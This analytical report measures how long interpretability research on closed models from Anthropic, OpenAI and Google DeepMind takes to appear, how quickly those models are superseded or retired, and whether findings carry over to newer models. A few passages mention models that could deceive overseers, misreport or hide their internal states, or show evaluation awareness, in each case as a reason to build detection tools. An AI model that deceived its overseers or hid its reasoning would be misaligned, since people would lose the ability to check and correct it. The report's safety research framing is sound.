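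Whether GPT-4o had been superseded is debatable, because OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a preview and deprecated it on 14 April 2025, the day it released GPT-4.1. If GPT-5 counts as the first real successor to GPT-4o, the June 2025 study came out 50 days before the model was superseded. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also debatable, because Gemini 3 Flash was still a preview in January 2026. The table counts previews because customers can already use them. If neither model counts as superseded, the total falls from eight of eleven to six, so the share is between 55 and 73 per cent.

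Most of the models already had a successor in their tier when the findings appeared, whether we count every production model in each paper or only the main one. Anthropic's seven papers contain 20 pairings of a paper with a production model, including nine from the introspection paper. The model had been superseded in 15 of those 20 pairings (75 per cent). For the main models alone, the figure is four of seven.

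### The strongest model available

The newest model in a tier can be much weaker than the best model its developer sells. Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, was never Anthropic's strongest model, because Claude 3 Opus went on sale the same day.

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough comparison. It combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model. Epoch AI explains that only the differences between scores are meaningful. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

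By this index, in all eleven cases the developer already offered a stronger model than the one studied. In seven cases, the studied model had been its developer's strongest at release. The other four studies concern Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku (twice) and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were never their developers' strongest models.

Some of the differences are too small to show that the newer model was better. Opus 4.1 scored 144.4 and Sonnet 4.5, released a month before the introspection paper, scored 146.9, but Epoch's 90 per cent confidence intervals for the two overlap. The intervals also overlap for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

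In the broadest sense, a model is superseded once any company offers a stronger one. The models in all eleven studies had been superseded in this sense too when the findings appeared. The table below uses scores from a single edition of Epoch's index, with data from 1 September 2026.

| Study | Model and score | Highest-scoring model at publication | Gap when the model was released | Gap at publication |
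|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, 119.8 | GPT-4o, 128.8 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 127.4 | o1, 142.7 | 9.2 | 15.2 |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 127.4 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | 9.2 | 22.9 |
| Lindsey, on introspection | Claude Opus 4.1, 144.4 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 146.9 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | 3.1 | 11.6 |
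| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, 155.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 146.9 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 3.1 | 15.6 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, 126.2 | GPT-4o, 128.8 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, 128.8 | o3-pro, 147.5 | 0 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI, on helpful assistant features | GPT-4o, 128.8 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1, then GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | 0 | 24.3 or 26.3 |
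| Kramár and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 140.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | 7.0 | 14.6 |

Each gap is the difference between two unrounded scores. At publication, the median gap between the studied model and the leading model was 14.6 points. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the model in a typical study was about a year behind the leader. If the relation between scores and time horizons still held, the leading model could handle tasks seven or eight times as long as the studied model could.

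Only part of that gap is due to the lag. Claude 3 Sonnet was already 6.7 points behind when it went on sale, because Anthropic had designed it as a mid-sized model, and the gap grew by only 2.3 points before the paper appeared. GPT-4o, by contrast, led the index when OpenAI released it, so its whole gap of 18.7 points opened up during the 401 days before the study. Across the eleven studies, the gap grew by a median of 7.6 points between release and publication, or roughly six and a half months of progress at Epoch's rate.

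GPT-4 has the smallest gap, despite having the longest lag of the early studies, because the best score rose slowly at the time. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since, and Claude 3 Opus then overtook it by only 0.3 points. GPT-4 was therefore closer to the best score after 450 days than Sonnet 4.5 was after 185 days in 2025 and 2026. This depends on which version of GPT-4 OpenAI studied, because the June 2023 update scores only 121.9, which would make the gap 6.9 points. The confidence intervals for these early models also extend several points on each side.

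It would be hard for any internals study to appear while its model still led the industry. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The shortest lag among the eleven studies was longer, at 78 days. Since none of the studies appeared while its model led, this measure does little to distinguish slow developers from quick ones. The comparison within a tier is more useful for that, and the capability gap is better for judging how far the evidence is from the most powerful systems in use.

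The exact figures depend on how Epoch dates and scores the models. Epoch dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025, four days after the attribution-graph study. If the model was already available when the study appeared, the gap was 17.2 points instead of 15.2. Epoch recalculates all scores as new results come in, so mixing editions can produce false differences. Claude Fable 5, for example, scores 161.0 in an earlier edition and 162.5 in the one used here. The September edition has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, so the gaps for the May and July 2026 papers would be larger if that model outperformed the ones listed.

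### Deprecation and retirement

A developer usually keeps selling a model for months after releasing its successor. Anthropic deprecated Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 January 2025, seven months after releasing its successor and 245 days after the paper on it. It deprecated Claude 3.5 Haiku on 19 December 2025, 267 days after the attribution-graph study and 59 days after the counting study. It deprecated Opus 4.1 on 5 June 2026, 219 days after the introspection paper. It deprecated Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026, 181 days after the emotion paper and 86 days after the workspace paper.

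Readers of all seven Anthropic papers could still use the main model on the day of publication. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who published in May 2026, also included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had retired 77 days earlier. The retirement probably mattered little, because much of the work on that model used a variant with a hidden motive, which customers could never have used.

The introspection paper is a stronger example, because Lindsey compared nine production models. On 29 October 2025, when the paper appeared, two of the nine were retired and two were deprecated:

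| Model | Successors in the tier by 29 October 2025 | Deprecated | Retired | Days of access left (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 280 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 229 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 229 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 113 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 3 | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 0 |
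| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | 19 December 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 113 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 68 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5 | 21 January 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2 | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 173 |

On 28 October, the day before the paper came out, Anthropic retired the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and announced that it would also retire Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two days before publication, only Claude 3 Sonnet had been unavailable. Across all 20 pairings of an Anthropic paper with a production model, the model was deprecated or retired in five (25 per cent), compared with the 75 per cent in which it was superseded.

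OpenAI's case is more complicated because it keeps several dated versions of each model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the original GPT-4, from March 2023, as a legacy model from 13 June 2023, when the company released an update. OpenAI said then that it would retire the original in June 2024 at the earliest, and from 10 January 2024 only existing users could keep using it. When OpenAI published its study on 6 June 2024, new users could still use the June 2023 update but not the original.

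On the day the study appeared, OpenAI deprecated GPT-4-32K, the versions of GPT-4 that accept longer texts, and recommended GPT-4o in their place. There is no sign that the researchers used the 32K versions, so the study still counts as research on a model that had not been deprecated.

OpenAI announced on 26 September 2025 that it would shut down the original GPT-4, and did so on 26 March 2026. On 22 April 2026 it deprecated the June 2023 update of GPT-4 and the first version of GPT-4o, with a shutdown date of 23 October 2026. According to a newer list from OpenAI, the company deprecated the two later versions of GPT-4o on 14 October 2026 and will shut them down on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy is to give at least six for generally available models.

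OpenAI deprecated one version of GPT-4o, "chatgpt-4o-latest", on 18 November 2025, shortly before the second study of the model appeared in December. It removed that version from the API in February 2026. The dated versions remained available, and OpenAI does not say which version either study used.

### The time left for outside checks

Once a model is retired, outsiders can no longer compare a published finding with the behaviour of the model it describes. The time they have is

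**time left = date of retirement − date of first publication**

which is the same as the model's total time on sale minus the publication lag. A developer that keeps its models on sale for longer can therefore publish later and still leave more time for checks.

| Study | Model | Retirement | Days left after publication (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 July 2025 | 426 |
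| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 February 2026 | 329 |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 February 2026 | 121 |
| Lindsey, on introspection | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 280 |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 (scheduled) | 242 |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | not before 5 February 2027 | at least 274 |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 (scheduled) | 147 |
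| the same | Claude Opus 4.6 | not before 5 February 2027 | at least 214 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, original version | 26 March 2026 | 658 |
| the same | GPT-4, June 2023 update | 23 October 2026 | 869 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, first version | 23 October 2026 | 492 |
| OpenAI, on helpful assistant features | GPT-4o, first version | 23 October 2026 | 296 to 326 |

Despite OpenAI's long lag, outsiders had 658 days to test the original GPT-4 after publication, 232 more than they had with Claude 3 Sonnet, because OpenAI kept GPT-4 available for 1,108 days. The Claude models in the table that have a retirement date were on sale for between 365 days (Opus 4.1) and 504 days (Claude 3 Sonnet), so a lag of a year can use up most of the time available. Gurnee and colleagues published 74 per cent of the way through Claude 3.5 Haiku's time on sale (arithmetic).

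Even while a closed model is on sale, outsiders can check little more than its behaviour. They can give Claude 3.5 Haiku the same couplets or lines of text and see whether it produces the same output, but they can't repeat the experiments on its internals.

The GPT-4o study is a partial exception. OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service, so an outside team could train its own copy of GPT-4o on bad advice and test whether it became malicious in general. That option ended sooner than ordinary access. On 7 May 2026, 323 days after the study, OpenAI closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and in July it extended the ban to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can create new fine-tuned models until 6 January 2027.

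Smaller changes to an API can also make an experiment harder to repeat. Lindsey produced the example conversations in the introspection paper at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token. From the Claude 4.7 generation onwards, Anthropic rejects any temperature other than the default. Anyone who tries the same prompts on a newer model therefore cannot match the original conditions, even though that model is on sale.

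Anthropic lists among the downsides of retiring models that "Researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies." Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), published six days after the introspection paper, adds that there is still a lot to learn from past models, especially by comparing them with modern ones. The introspection paper makes this kind of comparison. Two of its nine models were already unavailable on the day it appeared, so outsiders could not have repeated even the text-only parts in full.

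The company says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. It has promised to preserve model weights for at least as long as the company exists, and says it is exploring ways to keep some models publicly available after retirement.

Partner clouds set their own retirement dates and may withdraw a Claude model earlier or later than Anthropic does. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown date.

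## What sets the length of the lag, and has it shortened?

The lag between a model's release and a paper on its internals has not clearly shortened. Anthropic's one paper from 2024 had a lag of 78 days, and its median lag was 143 days for papers published in 2025 and 151 days for those published in 2026. Findings reach the public sooner only if system cards, which come out with the model, count as published research.

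Only eleven studies of closed models have usable dates, and they come from three developers, so a single paper can move a year's median by months. The table uses the newest model in each study.

| Group | Studies | Median lag in days (arithmetic) | Range in days (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2024 | 2 | 264 | 78 to 450 |
| Published in 2025 | 5 | 351 | 85 to at least 567 |
| Published in 2026 | 4 | 168 | 91 to about 210 |
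| Anthropic | 7 | 143 | 78 to 351 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 450 | 401 to at least 567 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | about 210 | one study |
| All | 11 | 185 | 78 to at least 567 |

The overall median lag halved between 2025 and 2026, but mainly because the mix of developers changed. OpenAI published two of the five studies from 2025, both with lags of more than 400 days, and none of the four from 2026. Google's lag could be anywhere from 185 to 244 days, because the dates give only the month, but any value in that range would leave the medians for 2026 and for all eleven studies the same.

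### How the counting rule changes the result

| Counting rule | Median, all developers (arithmetic) | Median, Anthropic only (arithmetic) | Lags counted, all and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model in each study | 185 | 143 | 11 and 7 |
| Main model in each study | about 210 | 143 | 11 and 7 |
| Each model once, averaging its studies | about 200 | 121 | 8 and 5 |
| Only the first study of each model | 164 | 91 | 8 and 5 |
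| Every production model in every study | 256 | 236 | 24 and 20 |
| Newest model, plus six system cards at zero | 91 | 78 | 17 and 13 |

Follow-up studies lengthen the median lag because they come later than the first paper on the same model. Anthropic's median is 91 days for first papers on Claude models that were the newest in their studies. Counting every Claude model in every paper raises the median to 236 days, mostly because the introspection paper compared nine models, some from early 2024.

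The trend depends most on whether system cards are counted. Six of Anthropic's cards, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 5, are known to contain research on internals. Counting each as a study with a lag of zero lowers Anthropic's median to 85 days for 2025 and to zero for 2026. This method gives a short case study in a card the same weight as a long paper, and the count includes no cards from OpenAI or Google.

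Grouping the studies by the year of the model's release would make the lag appear to shorten even if it hadn't. A model released in 2026 can't yet have a lag of more than a year, whereas GPT-4o has been out long enough to have one of more than 560 days. Grouping by year of publication avoids this problem.

### More releases within the same lag

A lag that stays constant in days covers more new models when developers release them faster. The number of releases during a lag is roughly

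$$n = \frac{L}{g}$$

where *L* is the lag and *g* the average number of days between releases. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, a personal newsletter, calculates that the major AI companies together released a leading model every 29 days in 2024 and every 8 days in 2026. A lag of 143 days would therefore have covered about 5 releases in 2024 and about 18 in 2026. To cover only 5 at the 2026 pace, the lag would have to fall to about 39 days (arithmetic).

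Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) uses an unofficial list of 223 releases from ten companies. The list includes more models, so the gaps between releases are shorter, but the pace again rises about fourfold, over two years. By this count, 143 days would have covered about 8 releases at the start of the period and 36 at the end.

These are totals for the whole industry. For individual companies, SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) finds that two are releasing models faster and three aren't. Anthropic's launches show the change on a small scale. In the 78 days between the release of Claude 3 Sonnet and the paper on it, Anthropic launched only the Haiku model it had already announced. In the 91 days after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, it launched at least Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7.

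Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models on its capabilities index. Anthropic's median lag is nearly five months, so by the time it publishes a paper on one of its strongest models, outsiders may already have an open-weight model of similar ability to study. That model is only a partial substitute, because it could work quite differently inside.

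### Other measurements of the delay

Three audits from 2026 measure how old models are when papers about them appear. All three cover research that tests what models can do rather than research on their internals, and most of that research was done by people outside the companies that make the models.

The study closest in method is *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026), which counted the days from the release of the newest model in a paper to the paper's first appearance. Iacono chose 40 papers and reports from the year to July 2026 to cover a wide range of subjects, so they are not a random sample. The median lag was 281 days. Half of the papers had lags between 75 and 478 days, and the full range was 11 to 939. In 35 of the 40, at least one of the models tested had a public successor, and only three papers clearly reran any of their tests on a newer model.

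Iacono found a median lag of 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. Preprints are the fairer comparison for Anthropic, which publishes on its own website. Anthropic's median lag is 143 days, more than twice that of preprints. Research on internals probably takes longer than sending a model questions and grading the answers, but Iacono's sample is too small and varied to test that.

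A paper can be published quickly and still study an old model. One article in the audit came out three days after the journal accepted it, but the newest model it studied was already about 287 days old. In three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

In a much larger audit, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and could calculate a lag for 5,775 of them. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

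Some increase was inevitable, because a discontinued model gets one quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of models. Researchers offset about 56 per cent of the ageing by switching to newer models.

The medical audit also tested whether slow research explains long lags. The median randomised trial evaluated a model released seven quarters earlier, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. Trials take much longer to run, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the time the research takes. The main difference was that 62 per cent of trials used a discontinued model family, compared with 16 per cent of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials and other studies had almost identical lags, though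 the evidence for trials is thin because only 22 of them used such a family.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the lag in capability instead of days. They used an AI model to extract details from 18,574 papers in medicine, law, coding, education and science, and compared the strongest model in each paper with the best one available when that paper's researchers ran their tests. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch's index, and it grew by 4.07 points a year. Dividing the median gap by the index's recent rate of about 14 points a year gives roughly nine months of progress.

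That gap already existed at the time of testing, before any delay from writing or peer review. Part of it arose because researchers used small or cheap models when stronger ones were available. The gap may also be overstated, because most papers don't include the test date and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that included a test date and used a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

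### The age of the model and the age of the method

The audits suggest splitting the lag into three parts:

$$L = A + R + P$$

*A* is the model's age when researchers start working on it, *R* is the time the research takes, and *P* is the time from the end of the research to publication. *A* is negative if the developer's researchers start before release. Developers rarely publish the dates needed to calculate these. The introspection paper is a partial exception, with *P* accounting for at least 30 days of its 85-day lag.

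Anthropic usually had a research method before it released the model it would study. Its study of a one-layer model came out on 4 October 2023, 152 days before Claude 3 Sonnet went on sale and 230 days before the paper on that model. Templeton and colleagues recall that a major concern at the time was whether the method would work at all on large models.

The dates in RSS Parrot's feed show a similar order in two later cases. In October 2024 Anthropic published a preliminary note on crosscoders, which find features consistent across a model's layers. The features in the replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku also span layers. In December 2025 Anthropic published work on activation oracles, which turn activations into words, and in May 2026 it published the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, whose method also does this.

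| Earlier work on the method | Later study | Days from method to study | Days before the model was available | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer study, 4 October 2023 | Templeton and colleagues | 230 | 152 | 78 |
| Crosscoders, 25 October 2024 | Lindsey and colleagues | 153 | 10 | 143 |
| Activation oracles, 19 December 2025 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | 139 | 48 | 91 |

In these three cases, a study of a production model came between four and a half and eight months after the method was published. The lag depended on when in that period Anthropic released the model. Claude 3 Sonnet has the shortest lag because it was released about two-thirds of the way through, not because the research was quick. The day counts are calculated from dates, but this explanation is an inference from three cases, and choosing which earlier publication led to which study involves judgement,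 especially for the two later pairs.

Practice hasn't shortened the lag, perhaps because each of Anthropic's seven papers introduced a new method or substantially extended an old one. Developing the method probably took much of the time. When Anthropic's researchers applied tools they already had, as they did for the system cards, they could publish on release day.

### Computing costs and existing tools

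Training the tools also takes a lot of computing power. For a sparse autoencoder, Templeton and colleagues give the relation

$$C \propto F \times S$$

where *C* is the cost, *F* the number of features and *S* the number of training steps, with other settings held constant. Their largest autoencoder had 32 times as many features as the smallest, so it would have cost 32 times as much to train for the same number of steps. In practice the best number of steps rises with the budget too, and the trial runs added to the cost.

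The computing needed to train autoencoders probably delays some studies, because interpretability teams share computers with the people who train and run the models. The length of the delay is unknown. A developer willing to spend more on computing could train several autoencoders at once.

The cost also gives researchers a reason to keep using a model for which they already have tools. Anthropic published papers on Claude 3.5 Haiku 143, 351 and 549 days after its release. Lindsey and colleagues built their replacement model for the earliest of these papers, and Gurnee and colleagues also relied on sparse features of Claude 3.5 Haiku. OpenAI used one autoencoder for both of its GPT-4o studies. It is an inference that convenience drove the choice of model, but it fits the finding from medicine that long lags come mainly from studying older models.

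Outside researchers do the same with open-weight models. *MIB* (2025), a set of standard tests for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 Small, released in 2019. The paper describes GPT-2 Small as extensively studied, and prominence in the field was one of the criteria for choosing models. It also notes that GPT-2 Small may work differently from larger models trained on more data.

### Writing, outside comment and review

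Outside comment added several weeks to Anthropic's workspace paper and improved its evidence. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the workspace paper, describe the process in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had several rounds of exchanges with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey at the end of May and in early June 2026, while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions. The workspace paper came out on 6 July, at least 36 days after the exchanges began.

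One of their objections was that the draft had not shown ignition in Claude. According to the theory, ignition is the way information enters the brain's workspace, suddenly and either completely or not at all. Anthropic then added an analysis of ambiguous inputs. The early layers represented the ambiguity, but in later layers the J-space, the part of the activations that the model can put into words, quickly settled on one interpretation.

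Dehaene and Naccache also thought the J-space held too much. Anthropic had counted about 25 active concepts, while people can usually hold three or four items in working memory. In a further analysis, many of the concepts were related and belonged to about six coherent ideas. In another, the model did moderately worse at arithmetic when it had to hold a separate concept at the same time, which is a sign of limited capacity.

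The 36 days make up about 13 per cent of the paper's 280-day lag for Sonnet 4.5. Even if Anthropic had skipped outside comment, the paper would have appeared about eight months after that model's release.

Some research may also be finished some time before it is published. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists nine authors. Two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company within the month before it appeared, as Willison noted on the day of publication. They had probably finished their own contributions by the time they left. But a wait of a few weeks would explain very little of a 450-day lag, and the departures don't show that anyone held the paper back.

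Developers also have to decide what they can reveal. OpenAI's public viewer for GPT-4 included 65,536 of the autoencoder's 16 million features, about 0.4 per cent, and showed their activity on a public collection of text instead of OpenAI's training data. Anthropic also withheld some details of Claude 3 Sonnet. Preparing a publishable version must take some time, although neither company says how much.

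The evidence of deliberate delay is more direct for Google DeepMind, though it comes from press reports. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds, from the same report, that researchers said the company had held back work showing weaknesses in its own models and in OpenAI's.

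A six-month embargo could account for most of the seven-month lag of DeepMind's study of Gemini 2.5 Flash. But nothing shows that the embargo applied to that study, and a method for detecting misuse may not have counted as strategically sensitive. More seriously, review may stop some findings from being published at all. The medians above cover only published studies, so they leave out the worst delays.

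### Whether AI agents have sped up the work

AI models already help with research on internals, but there is little evidence that they have shortened the lag. In its *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could work out which of several similar features affected a model's answer. Researchers often have to make this judgement, and their usual evidence can mislead them.

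For example, two features were both active on the word "green" when a model was asked the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature concerned the numerical codes that web pages use for colours, and it mattered when the question was about the code for green.

The researchers put together ten groups of three to five features and asked Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. They scored the result as

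$$s = \frac{r - 1}{N - 1}$$

where *r* is the position Opus gave the correct feature and *N* is the number of features in the group. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing would average 0.5 (arithmetic). When Opus saw only the text on which each feature was most active, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words that each feature promotes, along with the later features it influences, improved the score to 0.355.

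Anthropic says the problem is far from solved. The test measures accuracy rather than speed, and it covers only ten groups, so even the improvement in accuracy is uncertain. A researcher would still have to check the model's choice by experiment but might need to try fewer features.

AI tools may save more time on searching, calculation and writing. Iacono produced his audit in two days with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, an OpenAI model. He says he has no comparison without AI, so he can't tell how much time it saved. His audit also didn't require experiments on a model's activations.

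The publication dates don't show a speed-up either. Anthropic's median lag was eight days longer in 2026 than in 2025, but with only three papers in each year, that difference is not meaningful. Faster research might not shorten the lag, because a team could use the time it saves to work on harder questions.

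## Do findings about a superseded model hold for its successor?

Some findings do hold. Researchers have found the same broad patterns in older and newer Claude models, though the effects often differ in size. None of the eleven studies shows that a detailed map of one model's features also describes the next generation's.

A study of a model's internals can produce a method, a general claim about language models and a map of one model. The emotion paper by Sofroniew and colleagues contains all three. The method is to average a model's activations over stories about each emotion, the general claim is that representations of emotions influence what a model does, and the map is a set of 171 vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

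Methods transfer best when a developer replaces a model, because researchers can apply them to the new one. A general claim may well be true of the successor too, but someone has to check. A map of the old model's internals transfers worst, because a vector's meaning depends on how training arranged that model's activations. In a separately trained model, the same numbers would mean nothing, and the vector might not even have the right number of dimensions.

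### Two views of the delay

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He said he would bet strongly that researchers could reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those estimates, the tools could come three to nine years after the systems they are needed for. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

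Amodei's argument is mainly about how fast interpretability tools improve, but the use he proposes for them is relevant to the publication lag. He wants developers to give each state-of-the-art model a "brain scan", correct its training and scan it again, much as a doctor checks whether a treatment is working. A scan of the previous model can't rule out a fault in the next one. Asking the new model questions is a poor substitute if the fault is deception, because a deceptive model could give reassuring answers.

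The existing maps are also incomplete. Amodei says researchers found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, while even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If Claude 3 Sonnet contains at least that many, its map covers at most about 3 per cent of them.

A study of an older model can't reveal an ability that first appears in its successor. Lindsey warned in the introspection paper that if newer models become better at reporting their internal states, they might also become better at misreporting or hiding them. He suggested that interpretability researchers may then need to concentrate on building "lie detectors" to check what models say about themselves.

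Anthropic's interpretability team later shifted towards near-term safety work, which fits the urgency of Amodei's essay but makes a complete map of any one model less likely.

The opposing view is that studying an older model is enough, because the results carry over. Researchers seldom argue for this outright, but many rely on it when they test a few models and draw conclusions about language models in general. The best argument for it is that successive models are made in similar ways. Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, suggest that a model learns to represent emotions because doing so helps it predict what people will write. Representing emotions would also help a successor trained on similar text.

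In his essay, Amodei encourages academics and independent researchers to join the field, noting that many parts of it don't require huge computing resources. Work on smaller models can help with the most powerful ones only if at least some of the results carry over, so his essay depends partly on that assumption.

### Using the same methods on newer models

Some methods take few resources to apply to a new model. For example, researchers need only about 1,000 prompts to recalculate the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

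Extensions of the lens take more computation. To cover words longer than one token, Anthropic's researchers ran the model a few hundred times for each of about 12,700 words, which works out to a few million runs. For a version that describes activations in whole phrases, which they tested on Claude Haiku 4.5, they had to fine-tune two additional models.

Methods also need some adjustment for a new model. For the introspection paper, Lindsey tried a range of layers and injection strengths on each model and compared the models at their best settings. A setting that works well on one model may fail on its successor, which could make the successor seem to have lost an ability.

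Anthropic has reused the emotion method on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card includes emotion probes among the methods for assessing the model's welfare. According to *Emotion Probes*, an outside summary of the card, researchers calculated the probes from activations on invented stories, as they had for Sonnet 4.5. Another outside summary, *Section 5*, reports that the preferences Mythos Preview expressed correlated with its internal representations of emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues had found the same kind of relationship in Sonnet 4.5, though it isn't necessarily as strong in the newer model.

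This kind of test can miss changes between models. Researchers choose the emotion words in advance, so if a newer model represented a state that none of the words describe, the probes could miss it and still give results similar to those for the older model.

Anthropic has also repeatedly used its method for suppressing evaluation awareness, and it affected behaviour noticeably less in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5. The tests differed, but part of the change may also have been deliberate, because Anthropic had altered Opus 4.5's training in response to the Sonnet 4.5 result. A finding can therefore go out of date because the developer acted on it. This is good for safety, but anyone who applied the Sonnet 4.5 result to Opus 4.5 would have been misled.

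### General claims tested on several models

Claude Haiku 4.5 directly succeeded Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it allows a fairly direct test of whether a finding about unspoken reasoning steps still holds. Lindsey and colleagues found that the older model represented Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. The workspace paper used a different tool to test for similar steps in the newer model. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When the researchers swapped the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

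Across 50 prompts, such swaps produced the matching answer in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If each prompt counts once, that works out to 27 successes for Haiku and 35 for each of the other two, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers also considered whether the "ant" vector might simply contain the answer "6". If it did, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it to find the number.

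The claim that models plan rhymes has also held up. The original finding was in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of planning in Opus 4.6, released 15 months later. In the workspace paper, Sonnet 4.5 was given a line ending in "night" and completed the couplet with "coming fight". When the researchers swapped the planned word "fight" for "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the plan also influenced the word before the rhyme. Evidence from three models, gathered with three different tools, makes it unlikely that planning is peculiar to one model, but these examples don't show how often each model plans.

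The introspection paper allows the widest comparison, because Lindsey ran the same four tests on all nine production models.

| Test | Result across the nine models |
|---|---|
| Noticing and naming an injected thought | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best; among the others, success did not closely follow capability |
| Naming an injected thought while copying the text correctly | All did well above chance; Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best |
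| Using earlier activations to judge whether a word was intended | Strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1; weaker but present in many others |
| Representing a word more strongly when told to think about it | All nine did so |

How well a claim carries over to a successor therefore depends on which kind of introspection it concerns. Tests of Claude 3 Sonnet alone would have shown that a model can hold a word in mind on request, but they would have given little basis for predicting how well Opus 4.1 notices injected thoughts.

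Even the result that held for all nine models differed in one detail between older and newer models. In the Claude 3 models, the word that the model was told to think about was still represented in the final layer, where it could affect the output. In Opus 4.1, that representation had faded to its normal level by the final layer. Lindsey compares the older pattern to an impulse to say the word and calls the newer one "silent". The difference matters for safety research because a thought that doesn't affect the output is harder to detect by reading what the model writes.

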